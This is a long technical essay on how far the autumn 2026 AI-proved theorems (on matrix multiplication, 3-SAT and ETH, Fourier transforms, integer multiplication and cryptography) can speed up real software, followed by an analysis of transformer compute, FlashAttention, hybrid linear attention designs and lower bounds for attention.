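Pass's algorithm is explicit enough to allow a calculation. Its basic step is a way of packing several polynomial products into fewer. Take a polynomial A with two coefficients, and six more, P₁ to P₆, also with two each. Multiplying A by one of the six takes three multiplications, so all of them take 18. Pass instead forms five combinations, Eⱼ = Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁, where z is the variable of the polynomials. Multiplying by z shifts the coefficients by one place, so each Eⱼ has three coefficients, and its product with A takes four multiplications. That is 20 in all. Adding the five products with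 suitable shifts gives

AE₁ + zAE₂ + z²AE₃ + z³AE₄ + z⁴AE₅ = AP₁ − z⁵AP₆,

because everything in between cancels. AP₁ occupies places 0 to 2 and z⁵AP₆ starts at place 5, so one can read off AP₁. Subtracting AE₁ from it leaves zAP₂, which gives AP₂, and the others follow in turn.

So far the method uses 20 multiplications for a job that needs only 18, but places 3 and 4 of the sum are empty. Pass takes another polynomial Q, multiplies its coefficients by a small number ε, and adds one of these scaled coefficients to the last place of each Eⱼ, which makes none of them longer. The two middle coefficients of AQ, multiplied by ε, then appear in places 3 and 4. Finding those two coefficients separately would take three multiplications, so the step does the work of 21 multiplications with 20, apart from an error that vanishes as ε approaches zero.

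Pass enlarges this gain by repeating the step in 2d variables. If each step turns c products into c + 2, the repeated version yields ((c + 2)/c)^(2d) outputs per product. Part of the gain is lost because the polynomials get longer and because he has to discard outputs that don't have the right form, and may keep as few as one in d + 1. All the products so far share the same A, and removing that restriction reduces the gain by nearly another factor of 2. Three copies of the construction, one for each dimension of a matrix product, then give a scheme like Strassen's for a v × v grid of blocks.

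With Pass's parameters, this scheme uses fewer multiplications than the textbook method only if

2(d + 1) < ((c + 2)(c − 1)/c²)^d.

The left side represents the losses from discarding outputs and removing the shared polynomial. The expression in the outer brackets on the right is the gain for each unit of d, after allowing for the longer polynomials. It is largest at c = 4, where it equals 18/16, or 1.125. Powers of 1.125 first exceed 2(d + 1) at d = 37, where 1.125³⁷ is about 78 and 2(d + 1) is 76. One factor in v is then (6⁷⁴/38)², so the grid has more than 10¹¹² blocks on a side, and the scheme applies only to matrices with at least that many rows.

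The true figure is far larger, because the margin is so narrow that recovering the fixed overhead takes thousands of rounds. More variables widen the margin. The best compromise seems to be a d of about 73 and some 50 rounds, which requires a grid of roughly 10^2,600 blocks on a side, not counting the extra work of removing ε. That is only enough to beat n³. With c = 4, the exponent cannot go below 2.56 however large d is. Improving on the old record of 2.371 requires a c of at least 10 and an even larger grid.

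Pass wanted a self-contained proof, which works however large the blocks are, so he did not optimise his construction for size. A different construction, perhaps Shpilka's, may need far smaller blocks. But they would have to be more than a hundred orders of magnitude smaller to matter, and that would require new mathematics rather than better code.

### What the lower bound still allows

The November theorem also leaves room for large improvements. For matrices with n = 8,192 rows, a common size in large language models, it sets a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications, or 319 million. The textbook method uses 550 billion, about 1,700 times as many. No known result rules out a method for this size that needs a thousand times fewer multiplications than the textbook one.

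There is also no evidence that such a method exists. Strassen's recursion, carried down to single numbers, uses 97 billion multiplications at this size, 5.7 times fewer than the standard method. The lower bound counts only multiplications and divisions, not additions, so a method that came close to it might still be slow.

Recent work by Solomonik and Bläser shows roughly what is achievable at realistic matrix sizes. It builds on a trick of Victor Pan's for computing two unrelated products, AB and UV, at once. The trick multiplies sums of the form (aᵢⱼ + uⱼₕ)(bⱼₕ + vₕᵢ), so that each multiplication contributes to both products, and then subtracts the unwanted cross terms. This subtraction takes few multiplications because the terms can be added up in groups first. For n × n matrices, the total is n³ + 3n² multiplications instead of 2n³, or 1.03 million instead of 2 million when n = 100.

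*Simultaneous Matrix Multiplication by Tensor Contraction Aggregation* (Solomonik and Bläser, 2026) extends the trick to many products. Its method can compute 14 unrelated products of matrices with 343 rows using 8⁹ (134 million) multiplications, where the textbook method takes 565 million. For 105 products of matrices with 14,641 rows, it needs 14.6 times fewer multiplications than the textbook method and 2.3 times fewer than Strassen's. Approximate versions need up to 19.5 times fewer than the textbook method, but the version with the largest reduction may get only a quarter as many digits right.

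These schemes are far from the record exponent, as Solomonik and Bläser say. They are useful to study because they start to reduce the number of multiplications at matrix sizes that people use, and because programs often have many independent products to compute. Nobody has yet shown that doing fewer multiplications in this way reduces running time. Each scheme adds up many blocks before it multiplies, and these additions are the part of Strassen's method that chips handle worst.

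### More multiplications in less time

Matrix products can also be made faster by doing many more multiplications than the textbook method, but at lower precision. Scientific programs usually need double precision, which is about 16 digits. AI needs far fewer digits, and chip makers have focused on low precision because AI brings in more money. NVIDIA's B300 can do over 4,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers but only a little over one trillion in double precision, a difference of more than 3,000 times.

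A program can exploit this by splitting numbers into short pieces. On a machine that handles only two digits at a time, 4,783 × 2,156 becomes (47 × 100 + 83) × (21 × 100 + 56). The four small products are 987, 2,632, 1,743 and 4,648, and they combine as 987 × 10,000 + (2,632 + 1,743) × 100 + 4,648 = 10,312,148. The same works for matrices, with one matrix for the leading pieces of all the entries and another for the rest. Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues developed this approach for matrix products, and it is now called the Ozaki scheme. Double precision takes about eight pieces per number, which means up to 64 low-precision matrix products, or 36 if the program skips those too small to affect the result. A newer version uses remainders after division by several small numbers and needs around 15 products.

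By operation count, all of these are a large step backwards. But 36 products that each run 3,000 times as fast take about an eightieth of the time, not counting the work of splitting the numbers and adding up the results. NVIDIA has added routines of this kind to cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic, so existing programs can use them with little or no change. The gain is large partly because the chip has so little double-precision hardware, and the same method would gain much less on a chip with more of it.

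Unlike Strassen's method, this approach leaves the additions inside the tensor cores, which do them as part of each block product. It also doesn't need enormous matrices. The exponent is still 3, and in theoretical terms only the constant factor changes, by getting larger. The approach mainly benefits simulations of things like weather and molecules, though. AI models already run on the low-precision arithmetic that these methods use, so they don't benefit in the same way.

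## Automated theory research: what it produces and what software can use

The 9/4 theorem was one of dozens of results that AI systems proved in the autumn of 2026. For such a result to speed up a program, someone has to choose a problem, prove the theorem, check the proof, understand it well enough to build on it, write the code and get people to use it. AI has made proving and checking fast, but few of the new results have got much past those two steps.

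One example is Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT, a form of the satisfiability problem. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of output. Even at $100 per million tokens, that would cost only $1,400. Ten days later, Anthropic announced the result with a full proof in Lean, on the same day that OpenAI announced a similar algorithm.

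Lean checks every step of a proof, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended result. Szeider did this for OpenAI's theorem within a day. He found, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the statement was correct, though its bound was weaker than the one in the written paper.

Understanding the proofs takes longer. Anthropic posted its paper on the website Hexagon, which labels the paper "Human understanding: some parts". In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Harvey (2026) wrote in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that OpenAI's employees mostly do not understand the papers they released. He relied on long discussions with Claude to follow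 one of the papers. Aaronson thinks understanding the new proofs might take years.

The theory conference STOC has changed its rules because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions must be public and carry their authors' names. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

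The two previous conferences had about 800 submissions each, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. In early November the STOC website listed 1,665, though some authors may have dropped out by missing the later video deadline. If each paper gets three reviews, that is about 50 reviews for each of the 99 committee members. Watching every video once would take around 700 hours.

But human understanding may matter less for software than for mathematics. Programmers use many routines without understanding the proofs behind them, and an AI system could implement an algorithm that no person fully understands. AI can also help simplify and improve the new algorithms. For most of the autumn's results, the bigger obstacle to using them in software is the content of the theorems themselves.

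### A faster Fourier transform

For about sixty years, nobody improved on the N log N growth rate of the fast Fourier transform. In early October 2026, OpenAI published a method that lowered the exponent of log N from 1 to about 0.9999999999999, according to Aaronson, though the number of nines is approximate. For million-point transforms, even with equal constant factors, that would save less than ten microseconds per year of computing. The applied mathematician Cook (2026) called the method faster "in some VERY theoretical sense" in *Faster Fourier Transform*.

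Seven weeks later OpenAI lowered the exponent to 1/2 and proved that it can go no lower. The exact result is that a Fourier transform needs N·(log N)^(1/2+o(1)) linear gates. A linear gate takes two values that are already available and forms a weighted sum of them, as Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains. The usual method consists of log₂N layers with N such gates each. If the constant factors are equal and the o(1) term is zero, the new method therefore saves a factor of

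N log₂N / (N √log₂N) = √log₂N.

| Points | Usual method | New growth rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10,240 gates | 3,200 gates | 3.2-fold |
| About 1 million | 21 million | 4.7 million | 4.5-fold |
| About 1 billion | 32 billion | 5.9 billion | 5.5-fold |

The saving grows so slowly that a larger constant factor can cancel it even for large inputs. If the new method's constant is c times the old one's, the two methods break even at 2^(c²) points, which is about 34 million for c = 5 and about 10³⁰ for c = 10. The o(1) term could also reduce the saving. If it raised the exponent from 0.5 to 0.75 at a million points, the saving would shrink from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold. Gate counts also leave out memory delays, so a program that does a quarter of the arithmetic could still be slower.

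OpenAI also found a way to multiply n-bit integers in fewer than n log n steps. This surprised Harvey, because most experts had believed the growth rate he and van der Hoeven reached in 2019 was the best possible. The new rate is n (log n)^(1−ε) for some small constant ε. Even if ε were as large as 0.1, the better growth rate would reduce the number of steps by a factor of only 1.4 for billion-bit numbers. *What AI math is like* (2026), a blog post by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explains the method in detail. Buterin considers most, but not all, of the new algorithms galactic.

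### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", each with at most three variables. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations of values to try. The best earlier methods take roughly 2^(0.39n) steps, so 100 extra variables multiply the work by about 500 billion. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed what became known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that better algorithms could not lower the 0.39 below some fixed ε greater than zero, so every algorithm would need at least about 2^(εn) steps in the worst case.

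The new algorithms disprove it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The fraction log log n / √log n replaces the fixed ε. It tends to zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed ε, which is what "subexponential" means here. But it falls extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, it is 0.97 for a million variables, so the algorithm is hardly better than trying every choice. The fraction drops below 0.39 only above about 10¹⁶³ variables.

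The real constants are much larger. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's algorithm as published beats older ones on general formulas only above 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. Majdoddin's improvements lower this crossover point to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. The crossover for counting the solutions of formulas with as many conditions as variables is about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every choice on formulas with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory. Both companies state in their papers that the algorithms are not meant to be run.

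Majdoddin worked with Claude models and finished the paper four days after the announcements, so AI sped up this follow-up work. But the paper shows that no algorithm that merges its data on a grid, as Anthropic's does, can help with general formulas with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables, whatever its constants. A usable version would therefore need a new idea as well as better engineering.

So the new algorithms are of no use to SAT solvers for now. Existing solvers already handle many practical formulas well, though some still take them exponential time, according to MIT lecture notes on satisfiability. A better worst-case method could help with those harder formulas, but all of them are far smaller than the new algorithms' crossover sizes.

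The disproof also gives subexponential algorithms for other problems that translate efficiently into 3-SAT. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) mentions vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest junctions that touch every road in a network. The translation doesn't help when the chosen junctions must also form a connected network, at least if that condition is written in the natural way. The formula then needs about n log n variables instead of n, so the exponent grows as n √log n · log log n, which for large n is worse than trying all 2ⁿ sets of junctions.

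ETH mattered mostly because theorists had used it to derive lower bounds on the time needed to solve hundreds of problems. Brunner and colleagues found that many of these bounds survive almost unchanged under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, an older and weaker assumption that the new algorithms do not contradict. One example is the problem of finding a round trip that visits every junction once on a map whose roads never cross. ETH implied that no algorithm could solve it in 2^(o(√n)) steps for n junctions. The older assumption still rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.49) steps.

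A stronger version of ETH, called SETH, is also false. SETH implied that no algorithm could compute edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, much faster than n² time. Some lower bounds for attention, a central operation in language models, also depended on SETH. Liu's estimate that 64 percent of textbook problems already have optimal algorithms assumed that several unproved conjectures were true, so it may now be too high.

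There may therefore be more room for faster algorithms than that estimate suggested, but the disproof does not provide any. The argument about edit distance shows how to turn a fast algorithm for comparing texts into a fast one for satisfiability, but not the reverse, so programmers still have the same methods for edit distance.

### Lower bounds

A lower bound doesn't make programs faster, because it only rules out algorithms. Aaronson recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in November. The standard illustration compares the determinant and permanent of a matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both are sums of n! products. The minus signs in the determinant allow many shortcuts, so programs can compute it in about n³ steps.

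No comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. VP ≠ VNP implies that no method that only adds, subtracts and multiplies can compute the permanent of an n × n matrix in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n. The best known methods take around n · 2ⁿ steps, or about 32 billion for a matrix with 30 rows. Theorists now know not to look for a polynomial method of this kind, but people who compute permanents will keep using the existing methods.

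OpenAI's proof of the 9/4 theorem contains another lower bound, on the size of Boolean circuits that test whether all the items in a list are different. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates like those on a chip. For decades, the best such bounds for problems of this sort were only proportional to the input size n. The new one grows as n times a power of log n.

According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI did not point out that this was a first. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it while reading the paper, which Zamir called "poorly written, long and obfuscated". The result has little practical use, since sorting a list already reveals any duplicates in about n log n comparisons. But a useful algorithm could go unnoticed in the same way, which is a reason for people or AI systems to read the new papers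 closely.

### Cryptography

In cryptography, by contrast, a theoretical attack can change software long before anyone can carry it out. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break widely used forms of public-key encryption. The US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024, although nobody had yet built a quantum computer that large.

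Waiting for a working attack would have been risky, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose messages must stay secret for ten years, replacing the encryption takes five years, and an attack becomes practical in twelve. Any message sent under the old encryption in the last three years of the replacement will become readable before its ten years are up.

Designers also want a large safety margin. Suppose the best known attack on a cipher takes 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 10¹³ years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. A new attack with 2¹⁰⁰ steps would still take 40,000 years. Nobody could run it, but cautious designers would start to replace the cipher because a later improvement might make the attack practical.

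On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and both companies reported them to the US government. The companies have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and say that NIST's post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics without these weaknesses.

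The companies are nevertheless moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. US agencies had already urged a faster switch on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the agencies' tone varied. Three agencies described no immediate and widespread threat in a statement, while the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice.

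Outsiders cannot work out the crossover size of an algorithm they have not seen, so they cannot easily judge how close these attacks are to practical use. The findings have still changed the plans of two large companies within months, far faster than most algorithms in the historical record reached software. The change will make the companies' systems safer, but it will not make AI cheaper. Post-quantum encryption also often needs more data. One NIST standard uses 1,184-byte public keys, compared with 32 bytes for a common older method.

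### What programmers can already use

As of early December 2026, there is no well-known example of production software that runs one of the autumn's new algorithms. A company could have adopted one without announcing it. That is very unlikely for 3-SAT or Pass's matrix multiplication method, because their crossover sizes are so large, but more plausible for a less-publicized algorithm with a smaller constant factor.

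Some computer-checked theorems are immediately useful because they are about existing software, so nobody has to turn them into a program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project also found bugs that people had missed for years. Such proofs mainly improve security, but they could sometimes save a little running time, for instance if a programmer removes a safety check after proving that it never fails.

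AI can also speed up programs without proving theorems. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Claude took just under four weeks to optimise more than 30 open-source models that scientists use to predict and design biological molecules. The models became about four times as fast on average. The new Fourier theorem would bring a similar speedup at a million points if its constant factor were no larger than the old one, but Anthropic is already releasing the optimised model code for biologists to use.

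## Where AI systems spend computation and which theorems could reduce it

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens and pass a list of d numbers for each token through a stack of similar layers. The model's width, d, is typically several thousand in a large model.

A standard layer has about 12d² weights, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes 24d² operations, all of them in dense matrix products. The layer also performs attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of them a list of numbers. To update a token, it multiplies the token's query with every earlier key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values with those weights. With n tokens in the context, the scores take 2nd operations and the averages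 another 2nd. Attention's share of the work is therefore

4nd / (24d² + 4nd) = n / (6d + n).

For a width of 8,192, the two kinds of work are equal at 49,152 tokens. The last two columns apply Amdahl's law to the extreme case in which one kind of work costs nothing:

| Context length n | Attention's share | Speedup if attention were free | Speedup if dense products were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 14% | 1.2-fold | 7-fold |
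| 49,152 | 50% | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 131,072 | 73% | 3.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1,048,576 | 96% | 22-fold | 1.05-fold |

These shares are for the last token in the context. Earlier tokens have fewer keys to compare with, so over a whole text of 131,072 tokens attention takes 57 percent of the computation. Training roughly triples both kinds of work without changing their shares.

A better method for multiplying matrices would therefore help most with short texts. One level of Strassen's method could remove at most an eighth of the dense work. That saving is 11 percent of all operations at 8,192 tokens and 3 percent at 131,072, before counting the method's extra memory traffic.

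Faster matrix multiplication would do little for attention itself. Attention runs in parallel "heads", whose queries and keys usually contain only 128 numbers each. The scores for one head form a table with n² entries, and a faster multiplication algorithm would still have to fill in the whole table. Only a method that avoids computing most of the table can have a better growth rate.

### Generating text is limited by memory

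Operation counts are a good guide to how long training and prompt processing take, but a poor one to how long a model takes to write an answer. The model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch all the weights from memory for each one. NVIDIA's H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from main memory. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and takes part in two operations per token. The chip can use each fetched weight for many users at once, and it needs around 300 of them to keep its arithmetic circuits fully used.

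Each conversation has its own keys and values, so serving more users does not help in the same way with attention. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Eight heads share each set of keys and values, so a conversation of 131,072 tokens needs 43 gigabytes of them, compared with 344 gigabytes if every head had its own. If the chip could hold them alongside the weights, fetching them would take 13 milliseconds per token.

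This kind of sharing goes back to multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) notes that the benefit was hard to see in early tests because they used small models, where memory was not a major concern. Josephson's team found that multi-query attention did not reduce the computation needed to train a small model.

A modest theorem does help reduce the time spent fetching weights. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Suppose the small model gives "cat" a probability of 50 percent and the large one gives it 30 percent. The program accepts a drafted "cat" three times in five, so "cat" is drafted and accepted 30 percent of the time. After a rejection, the program draws from the tokens that the small model underrated. A proof of a few lines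 shows that the output then has exactly the large model's probabilities. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google, who published the method in 2022, measured speedups of two to three times. The theorem establishes that a shortcut is safe rather than improving a growth rate, and programmers could use it right away.

### FlashAttention

Exact attention became several times faster after 2022, although it still takes on the order of n² operations for n tokens. Older programs wrote the table of scores to main memory, read it back to compute the weights, and then wrote the weights to memory. At 131,072 tokens, the table for a single head takes up 34 gigabytes.

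FlashAttention, by Tri Dao and colleagues, never stores the table. It processes the keys in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory, and for each query it keeps only the largest score so far (M), the total of the weights (Z) and the weighted sum of the values (S). When a new block raises the largest score to M′, the program multiplies Z and S by e^(M − M′). Then, for each score s in the block, it adds e^(s − M′) to Z and e^(s − M′) times the matching value to S. After the last block, S/Z is the exact answer, apart from rounding.

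Dao and colleagues measured the effect of this change on the attention layers of a medium-sized GPT-2 model during a training step, with texts of 1,024 tokens. The number of operations rose 13 percent, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, because the program recomputes scores instead of storing them. But memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, making the computation almost six times as fast.

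Theory about data transfers played a part in FlashAttention. Dao and colleagues proved how much data their method needs to move for a given size of fast memory, and that no exact method can achieve a lower growth rate across all such sizes. The practical benefit is smaller for a whole model than for attention alone. Josephson and his team combined FlashAttention with layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a network within a stable range, and a newer way of encoding token positions. The combination reduced the computation needed for a given training result about 3.5-fold in a model with 165 million weights.

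Later versions of FlashAttention adapted the code to newer chips. FlashAttention-3 reached 740 trillion operations a second on the H100, about 75 percent of the chip's maximum with 16-bit numbers. Better code for the same arithmetic could therefore run at most about a third faster on that chip.

### Which cheaper kinds of attention survived

Several groups meanwhile tried to lower the growth rate. Reformer (2020) used hashing to put similar queries and keys into the same bucket and computed scores only within buckets, so computation grew roughly as n log n. Performer (2020) approximated the exponential with random features. Neither method became standard in leading open models. Dao and colleagues' timings suggest this was partly because approximate methods began to overtake FlashAttention at 512 to 1,024 tokens, which left them little advantage at the lengths most models used then. They also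 gave different answers from exact attention.

Linear attention, the family to which Performer belongs, replaces the exponential of a score by a product φ(q)·φ(k), where the function φ applies to queries and keys separately. The sum over all earlier tokens then becomes

φ(q₁)·Σ φ(kⱼ)vⱼ + φ(q₂)·Σ φ(kⱼ)vⱼ + …,

with one term for each coordinate of φ, and the sums no longer depend on the query. The program can keep them in one table and update it after each token. If φ has 128 coordinates, the table for a head has 128 × 128 entries. Using and updating it takes about 4 · 128² operations per token, compared with 4 · 128 · n for exact attention, so the crossover size is only about 128 tokens.

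Unlike a galactic algorithm, linear attention has a small constant factor as well as a much better growth rate, but it doesn't compute the same thing as standard attention. The table can return a stored value exactly only if all the other keys are at right angles to that value's key, and 128 dimensions have room for only 128 such keys. After that, new tokens distort the values stored for old ones. DeltaNet, a later design, reduces this distortion by subtracting whatever the table already holds under a key before writing the new value. Gated DeltaNet also lets old entries fade.

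Developers have settled on mixtures. These are some of the open models from 2025:

| Model | Layers with full attention | Other layers | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (March) | 1 in 6 | Last 1,024 tokens only | Store of keys and values cut from 60% to under 15% of the weights' size, at 32,000 tokens |
| Qwen3-Next (September) | 1 in 4 | Gated DeltaNet | Over 10 times the output of an older model beyond 32,000 tokens |
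| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (September) | None | 2,048 selected tokens | Price of use cut by more than half |
| Kimi Linear (October) | 1 in 4 | A variant of DeltaNet | Up to 6 times faster generation at a million tokens |
| MiniMax-M2 (October) | All | – | Returned to full attention |

Qwen's tenfold figure overstates the contribution of attention, since the newer model also uses far fewer of its weights for each token. Kimi Linear allows a cleaner comparison because its developers also trained a version with full attention on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Kimi Linear did better on most tests. Because a quarter of its layers still use full attention, it can cut stored keys and values by at most 75 percent. The speedup can exceed fourfold because the freed memory lets a chip serve more users at once.

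MiniMax had the opposite experience. Its previous model, M1, used linear attention in seven layers out of eight. The company said that such mixtures had matched full attention on the usual tests, but that larger versions were worse at multi-step reasoning. It also found the supporting software immature. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the designs, sizes and tests differ. But they show that an efficient method can do well on common benchmarks and still be worse at something important.

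Theorists have a partial explanation of why mixtures work. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes a toy task in which a model must track whether a count is odd or even and later use the result to look up an item. A small mixture of Gated DeltaNet and attention solves the task in one pass, which neither component can do alone with numbers of fixed precision. Qwen3-Next was already using such a mixture eight months before the proof appeared.

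DeepSeek's method reduces the arithmetic of attention, but the total still grows quadratically with the length of the text. For each token, a small extra network, the indexer, gives every earlier token a rough relevance score, and full attention then runs only on the 2,048 with the highest scores. The growth remains quadratic because the indexer still compares each token with all earlier ones. By the published settings, the indexer needs about a seventeenth as much arithmetic per pair of tokens as full attention. The method therefore reduces the arithmetic of attention about 13-fold at 131,072 tokens, and the reduction cannot exceed 17-fold at any length. Quality hardly changed in DeepSeek's tests. Compared with the previous version, the score on one broad knowledge test stayed at 85.0, a mathematics competition went from 88.4 to 89.3, and Humanity's Last Exam went from 21.7 to 19.8.

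DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) also merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens before selecting among them. DeepSeek reports that, with a context of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent of V3.2's operations per token and a tenth of its memory for keys and values. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the attention designs of their strongest models, so the published designs may not be representative.

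### What the lower bounds rule out

*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that whether attention can be approximated in subquadratic time depends on the size of the numbers in the queries and keys. The result covers n tokens whose query and key vectors have dimension proportional to log n and entries no larger than B, with each score divided by the dimension. If B grows more slowly than √log n, an algorithm can approximate attention very closely in n^(1+o(1)) time. Once B reaches the order of √log n, no algorithm can do so in n^(2−ε) time for any fixed ε > 0, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH).

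The threshold reflects how large the entries must be for a single token to dominate. A token's weight exceeds that of n others combined if its score is about ln n higher than theirs, which is 11.8 for 131,072 tokens. With smaller entries, no score can be that much higher than the rest, so all the weights are fairly similar and a polynomial approximates the exponential well enough to allow the same rearrangement as in linear attention. With larger entries, the answer may depend on one key among n, which the algorithm has to find.

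Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* that Alman and Song had ruled out only very precise approximations. This left open a linear-time method with an error of, say, n^(−100), which would have been as good as exact. The 2026 paper closed this gap. If all values lie between 0 and 1, a program that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, and under SETH, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs. Even after any polynomial amount of work to prepare the stored keys, no method can guarantee to find, in much less than n steps per token, a small set of keys that receives a fixed fraction of the attention.

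SETH, the premise of these theorems, is now known to be false. How much that matters depends on how the proofs use it. They rely on it through the orthogonal vectors problem, in which the task is to decide whether two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each list, that never both have a 1 in the same position.

We can turn a satisfiability problem into an orthogonal vectors problem by splitting its variables into two halves. Take the conditions "x or y" and "not x or not y", with x in one half and y in the other. For each value of x, write a 1 for every condition it doesn't satisfy by itself and a 0 for the rest. This gives (0, 1) for x true and (1, 0) for x false, and the same for y. The vectors for x true and y false have no 1 in common, so together these values satisfy both conditions. With N variables, each half gives a list of 2^(N/2) vectors, and checking all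 pairs takes about 2^N steps. An n^(2−ε) algorithm for orthogonal vectors would therefore solve satisfiability in about 2^((1−ε/2)N) steps, which would contradict SETH.

The argument then reduces orthogonal vectors to the problem of finding two vectors that nearly match, and reduces that problem to attention, where the scores can represent distances and the averages reveal a close pair. So a fast attention algorithm would yield a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors even if SETH is false. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) states a quadratic lower bound directly under the hypothesis that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard, for any vector length that grows with n, however slowly.

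Refuting SETH did not refute that hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). It remains open, according to Chukhin's *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026). Nobody knows how to use the new satisfiability algorithms to speed up orthogonal vectors, and for vectors of length c log n the best method still takes n^(2 − 1/O(log c)) steps. Chukhin also proves, without unproved assumptions, that circuits with a fixed number of layers can hardly beat checking all pairs when the vectors are somewhat longer. Real programs are not limited to such circuits, so this result is only weak evidence about them.

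Another piece of support remains. SETH concerns conditions of bounded length, and Brunner and colleagues note that the corresponding hypothesis for conditions of any length is still open. The splitting argument also works for conditions of any length, but the vectors then have one position per condition and may be much longer.

Still, there is less reason for confidence than before October, when Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted another long-standing conjecture of this kind, as Chukhin reports. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three of n given whole numbers add up to zero, and theorists had expected it to need essentially n² steps. The new algorithm takes n^1.9992 steps when the numbers are not too large. A refutation might save little computation, though. Improving attention by the same power of n would save 1 percent at 131,072 tokens, assuming equal constant factors.

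The best algorithms for vectors of fixed length lead to a similar conclusion. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, and later Huang and Chen found methods that work for entries of any reasonable size. Both rely on the fact that low scores hardly count. A key that scores 20 below the best has a relative weight of two billionths, and 131,072 such keys together would weigh less than 0.0003. The difficulty is to find the high-scoring keys without checking them all, and Huang and Chen do it with geometric methods. For keys of d numbers, their running time grows as n to the power

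2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1),

where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down, leaving out logarithmic factors.

For d = 2 or 3, the number of steps grows almost linearly with the number of tokens. For d = 4 the exponent is 4/3, which would mean 2,600 times fewer steps at 131,072 tokens. For a typical head with d = 128, the exponent is 1.97, and the saving would be 1.4-fold with equal constants, up from 1.1-fold for Gupta and colleagues' method. But the constants depend on d, and methods that divide space into cells usually need a number of cells that grows very quickly with the dimension. The result also applies when the keys have low rank, meaning that they all lie in a space of few dimensions, so it could matter more if trained models turned out to need only a few dimensions.

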